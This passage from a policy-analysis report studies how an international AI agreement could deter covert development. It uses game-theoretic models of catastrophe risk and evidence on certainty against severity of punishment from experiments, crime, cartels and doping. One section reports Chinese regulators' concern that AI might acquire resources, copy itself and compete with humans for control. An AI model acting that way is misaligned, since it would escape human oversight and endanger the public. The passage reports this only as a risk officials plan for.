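Gan's payoffs allow a direct test of how much the danger contributes, since setting all three catastrophe probabilities to zero leaves everything else unchanged. When control is worth Z = 4, cooperation is then worth 2.8, a breakout 4.2 and a contested race 2.2. The prize is 1.4 and the penalty 0.6, so the deterrence threshold is 70%, compared with 32% at the paper's own risks. It rises to 88% at Z = 10 and 99% at Z = 100, and it approaches 100% as the prize grows. With the risks included, it levels off at 70%. (All of these figures are this report's arithmetic.)

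In this model, the remaining penalty of 0.6 is the development cost that a pause saves. Gan attributes the other 0.9, most of the original penalty, to the higher risk of catastrophe in a race.

The danger of the cheater's own project matters less when the prize is very large. If every outcome carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the threshold is 67% at Z = 4 and still approaches 100% as Z grows. Raising only the risk from a race to 40% lowers these figures to 44% and 75%. Also raising the risk from a breakout to 20% gives Gan's figures of 32% and 70%. Most of the deterrent against a bid for an enormous prize therefore still requires inspectors to find the project and a government to restart the race.

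If there were no chance of detection, a breakout would have to carry a 34% risk of catastrophe to deter cheating at Z = 4, and about a 55% risk for a very large prize. These figures are high because Gan's formulas treat a catastrophe as the loss of what the country values and nothing worse. A smaller risk would deter a government that considered extinction far worse than defeat, a possibility Roussel and colleagues allow for.

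### Dangers that a cheater may ignore or avoid

A catastrophe would also harm countries that had complied, and a self-interested cheater ignores that harm. Suppose a covert project has a 15% chance of ending in loss of control, in which case each of two countries loses 400, and otherwise wins the cheater a prize of 100. The cheater's expected gain is 85 − 60 = 25, so it goes ahead, even though the rival's expected loss of 60 leaves the two countries worse off by 35 in total.

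This objection is strongest for disasters that the cheater could survive. If the project would kill the cheater's own leaders and their families, those leaders have enough reason to avoid it even if they care about no one else. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger would keep a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives. It notes that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knows what nuclear weapons do, whereas the danger of a covert AI project is a disputed forecast.

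A cheater can also avoid much of the danger by aiming only slightly above the agreed limit. Suppose a full bid for dominance offers a prize of 100 with a 50% risk of a catastrophe that costs the cheater 500. Its expected value is −200, so nobody would attempt it. A system just above the limit might offer a prize of 10 with a 0.5% risk, for an expected value of about 7.5 if undetected. If governments feared AI more, they would probably set a lower limit, but that would leave more room above it for systems that were useful and still fairly safe.

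The smaller violation is easier to deter, however. A penalty of 10 gives it a threshold of 43%, compared with 91% for a safe prize of 100. Fear of catastrophe could therefore limit cheating to gains that ordinary sanctions can outweigh. This works less well if small violations are hard to detect, or if a government that gets away with one commits more until they add up to a decisive lead.

Leaders may believe that their project is safe. Someone who sees a 5% risk of catastrophe in pursuing a prize of 100, and expects to go undetected, will go ahead unless the catastrophe would mean a loss of at least 1,900, over three times the loss needed to deter them at a 15% risk. Cheaters are also likely to be optimists, because if ten governments make honest but different estimates of the same danger, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to start a project. A covert project may be more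 dangerous than an open one because it cannot easily ask outside experts to check its work, but that danger deters sponsors only if they recognise it.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a state might be reckless enough to go ahead with a project if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It considers those odds far too optimistic, but still recommends monitoring, clear warnings from a coalition of major powers and, if necessary, military force. Its case for deterring overconfident governments therefore depends on threats that they may not believe.

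Safety research would weaken the deterrent further if it made cheating and racing less dangerous, so an agreement that made AI safer could make cheating more attractive. Halving all three of Gan's catastrophe probabilities makes the prize and the penalty equal, at 1.05 each, and raises the threshold from 32% to 50%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a reason to expect the opposite. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can sustain restraint.

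Faster safety progress favours restraint in this model because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. Suppose full-speed development by both firms would raise their profits by 5% a year. If safety advances at a fifth of full speed, both firms do better by keeping pace with it once the effective disaster risk from racing reaches 4% a year. If safety advances at four fifths of full speed, a risk of 1% a year is enough. Both thresholds are this report's arithmetic from the model's condition.

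The result differs from that of halving the risks in Gan's model because firms in this model may advance as safety improves, which makes restraint more valuable too. An AI agreement could reproduce the effect by raising its capability limit as research justified it. If the limit were fixed, safety progress would make cheating safer without making compliance more rewarding. Even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race, though. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities. They model firms but suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

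### How officials see the danger

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite warnings from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This evidence shows that concern is widespread, but a country gives up little by signing a declaration, and we can't tell from the evidence how a leader would weigh a possible catastrophe against a chance at dominance.

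Chinese regulators treat loss of control over AI as a risk to plan for. According to NDTV's *Explained*, a framework released in 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". The authorities published a third version of the framework that September, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports.

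Beijing does not appear to think the danger justifies slowing down. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay in which China's minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. A government with that view may expect to control its own covert project. The minister also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and fear of a rival's AI can motivate cheating.

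In the United States, the starkest warnings have come from the AI industry. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to ETV Bharat.

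American officials have sounded less worried. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. A headline on the Romanian news site Digi24, which also published *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, quoted Trump as saying that the only control AI needs is a strong and intelligent president. A president who believed this would probably trust himself to keep an American project under control, though the remark includes no estimate of the risk.

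## Laboratory experiments on punishment and attitudes to risk

The deterrence thresholds so far mostly assume a risk-neutral government, which cares only about the average result. Many people aren't risk-neutral. Some would accept a worse average result to avoid a gamble, while others are drawn to gambles, and these attitudes change how likely detection must be to deter them from cheating.

Suppose a leader ends up with 0 if caught and punished, 50 by complying and 100 if a covert project succeeds. A risk-neutral leader complies if the chance of timely detection is at least 50%. A risk-averse leader values each extra unit less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the outcome, complying is worth 7.07 and success 10, so a detection chance of about 29% is enough to deter cheating. A risk-seeking leader values each extra unit more than the last. If utility is the square of the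 outcome, complying is worth 2,500 and success 10,000, so the threshold rises to 75%.

### Whether certainty or severity should matter more

Becker used his model of crime to compare two ways of raising the expected fine. The state can increase the probability of conviction p by some percentage, or it can increase the fine f by the same percentage. Both deter a risk-neutral offender equally. For anyone else, the increase in certainty deters more when

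[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]/f > U′(Y − f)

where Y is the gain from the offence. The left side is the average utility that an offender loses per dollar of the fine, and the right side is the utility lost if the fine rises by one more dollar. A risk-averse offender feels that extra dollar most, because it comes when he is already at his poorest, so severity deters him more. A risk-seeker feels it least, so certainty deters him more.

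Lawyers and criminologists have long believed that the certainty of punishment matters more to offenders than its severity. Mungan and Klick, in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, call this a 250-year-old presumption. Becker pointed out that if the presumption is true, his model implies that offenders are risk-seekers, at least over the range of punishments they face.

His result assumes that offenders keep the gain even when caught. A state caught in time with a covert AI project loses the prize, which makes certainty more valuable whatever the leader's attitude to risk. Suppose being caught leaves the leader in the example with 25 instead of 0. A 1% increase in the chance of detection then reduces the value of cheating three times as much as a 1% increase in the penalty if the leader is risk-neutral, and twice as much if the leader is cautious, with utility equal to the square root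 of the outcome. For the cautious leader, severity matters more than certainty only when punishment would leave less than about 9, which is close to ruin.

### Experiments with students, prisoners and quiz-takers

In *Deterring Collusion*, Block and Gerety (1987) tested the theory on 24 students at the University of Arizona. The students competed in sealed auctions to sell a fictitious product, and before each round they could talk and agree to keep the price high. If the winning price was above cost, a draw from a bingo cage decided whether the whole group had to pay a fine. The students earned an average of about $65, roughly a quarter of their monthly income.

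The groups colluded in about 97% of rounds when collusion had a positive expected profit and in about 2% when it had a negative one. The mix of certainty and severity made a large difference only when the expected profit was zero. In those rounds the expected fine was always $2.50, but the groups reacted very differently to the three ways of reaching it:

| Chance of detection | Fine | Rounds with collusion |
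|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | 10% |
| 25% | $10 | 54% |
| 50% | $5 | 70% |

The rare, heavy fine was the most effective deterrent, as Becker's result predicts for risk-averse people. The 97% and 2% figures may be more useful for an AI agreement. If others respond as these students did, the choice between more inspectors and heavier sanctions matters most when the chance of detection is close to the threshold, and very little when cheating is clearly a bad bet.

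Block and Gerety (1995), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions*, compared students with prisoners. The students again responded more to severity, but the prisoners responded much more to certainty. This would make sense if prisoners seek risk. The 1987 paper mentions that trials with prisoners needed the many combinations of fine and risk that made collusion a losing bet on average, though most were redundant for students. However, the two groups' hypothetical choices between gambles showed no difference in attitudes to risk.

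Students sometimes respond more to the certainty of detection than to the severity of the penalty. Nagin and Pogarsky (2003), in *An Experimental Investigation of Deterrence*, recruited 256 people to complete a survey and gave them a chance to earn extra money by cheating on a quiz. Fewer cheated when detection was more certain, but a harsher penalty made no difference. People who cared more about the present than the future were more likely to cheat.

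*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2009; journal version 2012) reports a more direct test. Friesen first had 139 students at the University of Queensland choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and from their choices she classed 83% as risk-averse and 4% as risk-seeking. The students then made 30 decisions about whether to pay to comply with a regulation or risk an inspection and a fine. They earned about 30 Australian dollars each.

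Raising either the chance of inspection or the fine made more students comply. To compare the two, Friesen raised the chance of inspection while cutting the fine to keep the expected fine constant. When violating had a positive expected profit, compliance fell significantly in six of ten of these comparisons and rose significantly in one. On average, each extra percentage point in the chance of inspection, offset by a smaller fine, reduced the chance of compliance by nearly one point. Larger fines therefore deterred violations better than more frequent inspections. Students who had chosen the safer lotteries also complied more often.

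### Why the results differ

One reason is that the researchers did not all compare equal changes in the probability and size of the penalty. Friesen notes that Nagin and Pogarsky described their probabilities and penalties only as "low" or "high", and she doubts that the two increases were equivalent. If the probability rose proportionally more than the penalty, its rise could easily have had more effect even on risk-averse people.

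The type of offence may matter too. Friesen cites an experiment by Anderson and Stafford in which severity had more effect when people were punished for contributing too little to a shared fund. In an emissions trading experiment, Murphy and Stranlund found that compliance stayed the same when they changed the chance of detection but kept the expected penalty constant. Two earlier simulations of tax evasion by Friedland and colleagues contradicted each other, but Block and Gerety point out that the players had little money at stake and so little reason to choose consistently.

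Differences between students and prisoners are harder to explain. Khadjavi, in *Deterrence works for criminals*, gave inmates of a German prison and a group of students the chance to take money from another person, with or without the risk of a fine. The risk of a fine deterred both groups. The prisoners included significantly more risk-seekers than the students did, but 81% of them were risk-neutral or risk-averse. In a preliminary draft based on a large survey of Czech inmates, Chen, Cingl and colleagues (2023) found that inmates were more risk-averse than other people. Risk-seeking therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the prisoners' response to certainty.

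Science News' *Weighing risks, convicts display blind spots* describes a study by the psychologist Thorsten Pachur and colleagues in which prisoners had more trouble than other men assessing the chances of big gains and harsh losses. People who respond weakly to the size of a loss will seem indifferent to severity even if they don't enjoy risk. Impatient people will also seem indifferent when a heavier punishment means a longer one, because the added years come last. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* shows that offenders who discount future money can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity for reasons other than a taste for risk.

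Impatience could matter for an AI agreement too. Extending an embargo from five years to ten might do little to deter a leader who expects to leave office in three, whereas earlier detection would threaten something the leader wants now. These experiments may also understate the value of inspection, because participants who were caught kept their gains in both Block and Gerety's auctions and Friesen's compliance game.

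### Gambling to avoid a loss

In Becker's model, each person has one attitude to risk, but the same person may be cautious about gains and take risks to avoid losses. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included this pattern in prospect theory, which they published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have or expect to have.

Block and Gerety describe a question in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two hypothetical losses, $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble loses $3,200 on average, $200 more than the certain loss, yet 92% chose it. Block and Gerety suggest that members of a cartel might likewise risk a large fine to avoid giving up their monopoly profits, even when collusion would lose them a little money on average.

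A government may see compliance in the same way if it expects the agreement to leave it behind. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and that doubling a gain or loss less than doubles its effect. Under these estimates, the deterrence threshold for the leader who gets 0, 50 or 100 depends on which outcome the leader regards as normal. If it is 50, cheating risks a loss of 50 for a gain of 50, and the threshold is 31%. If it is 100, complying is already a loss of 50 and cheating offers a way to avoid it, so the threshold rises to 54%.

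In Gan's model the follower is more tempted to cheat than the leader, but a reference point like this also gives a country that is losing its lead a reason to cheat. Leaders who had assumed their country would dominate AI might see equality with a rival as a defeat. An agreement that lets each side keep roughly its present position would probably be easier to enforce than one that requires either to accept a visible decline, though the two governments may disagree about what their present positions are.

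### Slim chances

Prospect theory also holds that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the weights to the choices of 25 graduate students. For a gain with probability p, the typical student's decision weight was

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

with γ at about 0.61, and about 0.69 for losses. The table gives the resulting weights (this report's arithmetic from their formula).

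| Stated chance | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 95% | 79% | 85% |

A 5% chance of winning therefore influences choices as much as a 13% chance should. This can make a covert project attractive even when its sponsors know it will probably fail. In an earlier example, the prize was 100, the penalty was 10 and the project had a 1% chance of success if undetected, which gave a deterrence threshold of 9%. If the government uses the weights above but otherwise values outcomes in proportion to their size, the threshold rises to about 42%. If it also counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the threshold falls back to about 16%.

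Overweighting small probabilities can also help enforcement, since people treat a 5% chance of being caught as 11%. It would help most with terrible penalties that other governments are unlikely to impose. A leader who sees a 1% chance that a covert project will start a war might treat it as 4%. But inspectors who are very likely to find a project deter cheating less than they otherwise would, because people treat a 95% chance of detection as only 85%.

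These weights describe people who knew the exact chances. A leader considering a covert project would have to estimate the chance of success from their own engineers' advice and the chance of detection from guesses about foreign intelligence. Overweighting would add to any error in those estimates. If an optimistic programme director reports a 0.1% chance of success as 1%, and the leader then treats 1% as 5.5%, the director's error does at least as much harm as the leader's, and probably more.

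### From students to heads of government

The few experiments that include professional decision-makers give limited grounds for expecting them to be more careful than students. *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (Hafner-Burton and colleagues, 2014) compared 509 university students with 92 members of the American policy elite, though it studied willingness to join trade agreements, not cheating. An enforcement mechanism made the students more willing to ratify an agreement, but skill in strategic reasoning had about twice the effect. The policy elite showed similar patterns, which suggests that students can sometimes stand in for officials. The results also suggest that strong penalties may attract governments that want to stop others from cheating, as well as deter those that might cheat themselves.

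Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. As prospect theory predicts, the politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the problem described outcomes as gains or losses. They were also more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they had already spent. If heads of government share this tendency, persuading them to abandon a covert project will be harder than deterring them from starting one, and sunk costs will add to the temptation that grows as the prize gets closer.

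The political scientist Joshua Kertzer reached a similar conclusion about elites in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He pooled 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. This makes it reasonable to take prospect theory seriously for leaders, but it does not show that the particular numbers from 25 graduate students apply to them. An average over many officials is also weak evidence about one unusual president.

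Practice may also affect people's choices. In one of Friesen's rounds, inspection was certain but the fine was smaller than the cost of complying, so violating was clearly cheaper. Yet 24% of the students complied. In a later round with certain inspection, only 4% made the wrong choice. A leader deciding whether to break an AI treaty would have advisers to catch such errors, but would not have made the same kind of decision a dozen times before.

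No laboratory stake resembles national dominance or the loss of a country. Block and Gerety argue that if people are cautious with modest sums in experiments, managers facing larger gains and losses should be at least as cautious. That may hold for company executives, but students in an experiment risk their own earnings, while a head of government can win personal glory from a gamble whose harms fall mostly on other people. The students also knew that the experimenter could collect the fine, whereas a leader pursuing decisive strategic advantage hopes that nobody will be able to impose a penalty.

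The parties to an agreement could not measure a foreign leader's attitude to risk as Friesen measured her students', and a change of government could replace a cautious leader with a reckless one. In the first example, parties designing inspections for a risk-neutral leader would aim for a 50% chance of timely detection. That would deter the cautious leader, who needs only 29%, but not the risk-seeker, who needs 75%. Raising the chance to 75% would deter the risk-seeker too, but the extra inspection would be unnecessary if no such leader took office.

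## Field studies of crime: certain punishment against severe punishment

Studies of real crime test deterrence at higher stakes than experiments on students, because a thief can lose years of freedom rather than a few dollars. But simple comparisons mislead. Cities with more crime tend to hire more police, which makes police look ineffective. In a 1988 survey of 22 papers, 18 found that having more police was associated with more crime or made no difference. Longer sentences are also hard to evaluate, because crime may fall when offenders are afraid or simply when more of them are locked up. To address both problems, researchers look for events that changed policing or sentences for unrelated reasons.

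### More police on some streets

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the Argentine government posted round-the-clock police guards at Jewish and Muslim institutions across the country. It chose the sites because terrorists might attack them, regardless of the local crime rate. This allowed Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, to measure the guards' effect on car theft. They mapped 794 thefts over nine months across 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods.

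Thefts on guarded blocks fell by 75% relative to blocks further away, but they did not fall one or two blocks from a guard. Jailing a thief would reduce theft on guarded and unguarded blocks alike, so the difference between blocks should reflect fear of the guards. Di Tella and Schargrodsky acknowledge that some thieves may have moved elsewhere in ways the study could not measure, which would make the true effect smaller.

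In the first full month thefts also fell one block away, perhaps because thieves had not yet realised that the guards had to stay at their posts. Inspectors allowed to visit only declared data centres would be similarly restricted, and a government would know this before it started cheating. The guards could also interrupt a theft, so part of their effect was probably deterrence by denial, which makes the result more relevant to detecting a covert project in time to stop it.

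A threat of punishment can deter less once people learn their real chance of being caught. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level above a set limit, and deaths and serious injuries dropped noticeably, especially on weekend nights. Most of the gain disappeared within a few years. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017) reports the sociologist H. Laurence Ross's explanation that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chance of being caught. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven.

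### Longer sentences

California's "three strikes" law of 1994 imposed 25 years to life for a third felony conviction if the first two were for serious or violent felonies. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared released prisoners who had all been tried twice for such crimes. Some had two strikes, while others had only one because they were convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. If luck largely decided which group a person fell into, the groups differed mainly in the sentence they faced for another felony conviction.

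In Roodman's rerun of the California data, people with two strikes were arrested about 15% less often per year than the comparison group. The sentence they faced was roughly four times as long, so each 10% increase in severity reduced arrests by only about 1.2%. The two groups also differed somewhat from the start, with fewer earlier arrests among those with two strikes. The reduction was almost entirely in drug crimes. For the major crimes that the FBI tracks, the difference was 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

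Severe punishment may even have done harm. Marvell and Moody (2001) found that three-strikes laws in 24 states were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They suggest that a few criminals killed victims and witnesses to avoid being identified. Other changes in those states could have contributed to the increase, but the explanation fits Stigler's warning about marginal deterrence. A government that expected the maximum penalty for a small breach of an AI agreement might likewise expel the inspectors and speed up its project.

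Italy provides the best evidence that severity can work. In 2006 its parliament cut up to three years from most prisoners' remaining sentences and released about 22,000 people on one day. Anyone released who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the time that had been cut, on top of the new sentence. Two people with identical four-year sentences could therefore leave prison with one year or two and a half years to serve if they reoffended, depending only on when they had gone in.

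Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, found that each extra month of suspended sentence reduced the chance of reoffending within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5%. They estimate that a 10% longer expected sentence cuts reoffending by around 7%, a far larger effect than in California. People with relatively long original sentences did not seem to respond.

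Roodman notes that the prisoners who faced more prison time if they reoffended had also served less time before release. If prison makes people more likely to offend, the shorter stay could explain some of the result, though his best guess is that deterrence explains much of it. He adds that the threat was unusually vivid because each person knew the exact penalty. An AI agreement could copy this by suspending existing restrictions on chip exports and restoring them automatically after a violation. The cheater would then know the penalty in advance, and the other parties would not have to negotiate a new one.

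These estimates do not show that raising the certainty of punishment always deters more crime than raising its severity by the same percentage. Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimate that 10% more police presence reduces car theft by about 2–3%, a larger reduction than the Californian estimate for longer sentences but a smaller one than the Italian estimate. A 10% increase in police presence also need not raise the chance of arrest by 10%. The case for certainty rests more on how many studies find that police reduce crime, and how often studies of longer sentences find little effect.

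### Swift, certain and mild punishment

Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, set up a probation programme called HOPE to make punishment certain without making it harsh. People in the programme had to call a hotline every morning to learn whether they had a drug test that day. Anyone who failed or missed a test went to jail almost immediately, but only briefly. In a randomised trial with 493 people, 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive after a year, compared with 46% under ordinary probation. The HOPE group also spent about half as many days incarcerated.

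The US Department of Justice then funded trials in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, with about 1,500 people in all, and another in Delaware. The table shows the share of people arrested, using figures that Roodman collected.

| Trial | Follow-up | Ordinary probation | HOPE or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 12 months | 47% | 21% |
| Hawaii | 76 months | 47% | 42% |
| Four states | 650 days | 44% | 40% |
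| Delaware | 18 months | 56% | 53% |

The two Hawaiian follow-ups probably counted arrests differently, since the figure for ordinary probation did not rise in more than five years. The later gap may also understate HOPE's effect, because 35% of the comparison group had eventually joined HOPE. But the trials in the four other states were clearly disappointing, since the gap there could easily be due to chance and convictions did not fall.

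The new sites had mostly delivered the quick and reliable sanctions they promised, so poor execution doesn't obviously explain their results. Alm nonetheless blamed departures from his model and said that HOPE had never relied on sanctions alone. Mark Kleiman, who had helped evaluate the original, thought the new trials were too rigid. The disagreement is unresolved, so the Hawaiian result can't support a claim that mild but certain penalties will work in an AI agreement, particularly since it is far easier to detect violations with a drug test than it would be to find a hidden data centre by inspection.

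### What the reviews conclude

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin restates the conclusion of his influential 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. He separates being caught from being convicted and imprisoned, because people can lose their reputation and job after an arrest whatever the court decides. He also argues that introducing a short sentence where there was no punishment may deter a good deal, but adding years to an already long sentence does little. In Florida, for example, sentences become much harsher at 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age.

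Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, also found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Roodman is more sceptical, finding "little convincing evidence" that more frequent or longer prison sentences deter crime at today's American levels of imprisonment. Nagin and the economist Steven Durlauf had earlier proposed moving money from prisons to police, though they called their conclusions tentative.

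In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review written for an American project on strategic deterrence, Tyler (2024) ranks certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity, but stresses that all the effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also cites an estimate that a perceived chance of punishment below roughly 30% has little or no effect.

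That estimate seems to conflict with the laboratory finding that people give small probabilities too much weight, possibly because experimenters tell their subjects the odds, while offenders have to guess them and may round a small risk down to zero. For an AI agreement, the lower estimate is safer to plan for. The 9% chance of timely detection that should in theory deter a long-shot project might not work, because leaders might ignore a risk that small.

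All of this counts against Becker's combination of rare detection and enormous fines, but the penalty still matters. In a New Jersey experiment with 198 people who owed court-ordered payments, 39% of those threatened with jail paid in full, compared with 13% of the others. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin uses it to argue that certainty deters only if the consequence is "sufficiently costly".

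### Cartels

Price-fixing resembles treaty cheating more than car theft does, because organisations plan it carefully, hide it and can make a lot of money from it. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that an American cartel had at most a 13–17% chance of being caught in any one year. They studied only cartels that the authorities had caught, so the rate for all cartels may be lower. At 15% a year, a cartel has a 56% chance of being caught within five years (this report's arithmetic).

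Cartel fines are often small compared with the gains. European Union law caps a company's fine at 10% of its annual worldwide turnover. Suppose a company earns 100 a year in revenue from a single product, and a cartel lets it charge 10% more for five years. Ignoring lost sales, it gains about 50 and can be fined about 10, so it would profit even if it were sure to be caught. Customers can also sue for damages, and the United States can imprison executives, but Connor and Lande (2012), in *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy*, estimated that all American sanctions combined were only 9–21% as large as they should be. Companies keep forming cartels, as one would expect when the penalty is capped and the prize is large.

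Leniency for cartel members who confess may have deterred cartels more than heavier fines would have. Since 1993 the United States has promised automatic immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation begins, so each member has reason to fear that another will confess first. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked at how the number of discovered cartels changed over time. Discoveries rose around the start of the programme and then fell below their earlier level. He attributes the rise to better detection and the fall to companies forming fewer cartels.

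A government running a covert project alone has no partner to betray it, but it depends on engineers, chip smugglers and perhaps a country that hosts its data centres. An agreement could offer immunity, money or asylum to the first of them to come forward, which would raise the chance of detection without more inspectors. This would probably work less well than it does for cartels, because an engineer who informs on a national security project risks far more than an executive who confesses to price-fixing. The engineer may also believe in the project.

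### Doping in elite sport

Athletes offer a test of whether a prize can be so attractive that no penalty will deter people from pursuing it. Starting in the 1980s, the American physician Bob Goldman asked elite athletes whether they would take a drug that guaranteed a gold medal but killed them within five years. He reported that about half said yes. Writers have repeated the figure as evidence of what ambitious people will risk.

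Connor, Woolf and Mazanov (2013), in *Would They Dope?*, asked 212 track and field athletes whether they would take an illegal and deadly drug to win, and only two said yes. When the drug was illegal but not deadly, 25 said yes, and when it was deadly but legal, 13 did. The answers are hypothetical, and some athletes may have been reluctant to admit that they would break the rules. Still, the results give little support to the idea that elite competitors will do anything to win, and they suggest that a severe enough penalty deters most people.

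Real penalties in sport are much milder, and doping is common. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) estimated that about 44% of athletes at the 2011 world championships had doped in the past year. In the survey, chance decided whether each athlete answered the doping question or a harmless one, so a "yes" incriminated nobody. Only 1–2% of the samples anti-doping authorities test each year are positive, and in 2011 the usual ban for a first offence was two years.

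Sports authorities can also keep samples for up to ten years, test them again with better methods and take back medals from athletes who cheated. An AI agreement lacks this remedy, because no one can take a decisive strategic advantage away from a government that has already won it.

### From crime to treaties

The evidence on certainty comes mostly from crimes whose penalties are already heavy compared with the gain. Take a thief who gains 10 from a crime and loses 100 if caught, and who keeps the gain either way. Raising the chance of being caught from 5% to 15% turns an expected profit of 5 into a loss of 5. For a government sure that its project will succeed if undetected, with a prize of 100 and a penalty of 10, the same change only reduces the value of cheating from 94.5 to 83.5. If detection cannot rise above 15%, the penalty must be about 567. (All of this is the report's own arithmetic.)

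Even if certain punishment deters better than severe punishment, a small penalty may therefore not be enough to protect an agreement against a vast prize. Nagin's diminishing returns suggest that adding ten years to a 25-year sentence may achieve little, but an AI agreement would start with hardly any established penalty, so the first serious one could make a large difference.

Drivers and thieves also learn the real odds of being caught from their own experience and from what happens to people they know. A bid for dominance would happen perhaps once, so leaders would have no such experience. Inspectors might therefore deter them through an undeserved reputation, or fail to deter them despite being very good at finding violations. Regularly exposing small violations could help by showing leaders that inspectors detect cheating. Tyler finds that deterrence works better for economic crimes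 than for emotional ones. A carefully planned AI project resembles burglary more than a fight in this respect, though fear of a rival could make the decision more emotional.

The largest difference between enforcing criminal law and enforcing an AI agreement is who punishes. Unlike governments, courts need not fear retaliation or lost trade, yet even they avoid penalties they consider extreme. Ross noted that in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries British judges often imposed death sentences that the authorities seldom carried out.

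A rival is also a poor judge, because it gains from weakening the accused. According to Tyler, people comply more because they see an authority as legitimate than because they fear punishment, and they judge legitimacy largely by whether procedures are fair. His evidence concerns citizens and their own police and courts, so his conclusions may not apply between competing powers. Shared rules of evidence and a chance to answer an accusation would still be easy to include in an agreement, and they would make it harder for a cheater to dismiss a finding as its rival's propaganda.

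## Statistical studies of leaders, regimes and arms agreements

The timing of a penalty can matter as much as its size. Economists usually add time to a model of cooperation by having the same players meet repeatedly. Each player has a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is the present value of one unit received in the next round.

Suppose each round has the payoffs in Gan's model. A complying country keeps getting C, the value of cooperation, while a cheater gets T once from its breakout and then R in every round of the race that follows. Complying is at least as good when

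δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With Gan's numbers, the minimum is 32%, the same as the deterrence threshold, because T − C is the prize and T − R is the prize plus the penalty. If each round lasted a year, a government that valued next year's results at least half as much as this year's would comply.

The formula works only if the rival can always respond in a later round. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that chance, and patience might then make cheating more attractive, because a patient government places more value on decades of dominance. The effect of patience therefore depends on whether the prize or the penalty would come first.

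### Impatient and insecure leaders

Suppose a leader discounts the future at a rate of 0.3 a year, which combines impatience with the risk of losing office. An outcome t years away then keeps e^(−0.3t) of its value, which is 74% after one year and 41% after three. If the prize and the penalty are equally large and arrive together, the deterrence threshold is 50%. It falls to 35% if the project takes three years to succeed and the penalty arrives after one, and rises to 65% if the project succeeds within a year and the penalty takes three years to hurt.

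A short time horizon therefore discourages slow projects that rivals would find early, and encourages quick ones that deliver the prize before the penalty arrives. It does little to offset an enormous prize. A prize ten times the size of the penalty would have to arrive 7.7 years after the penalty for the threshold to fall to 50%.

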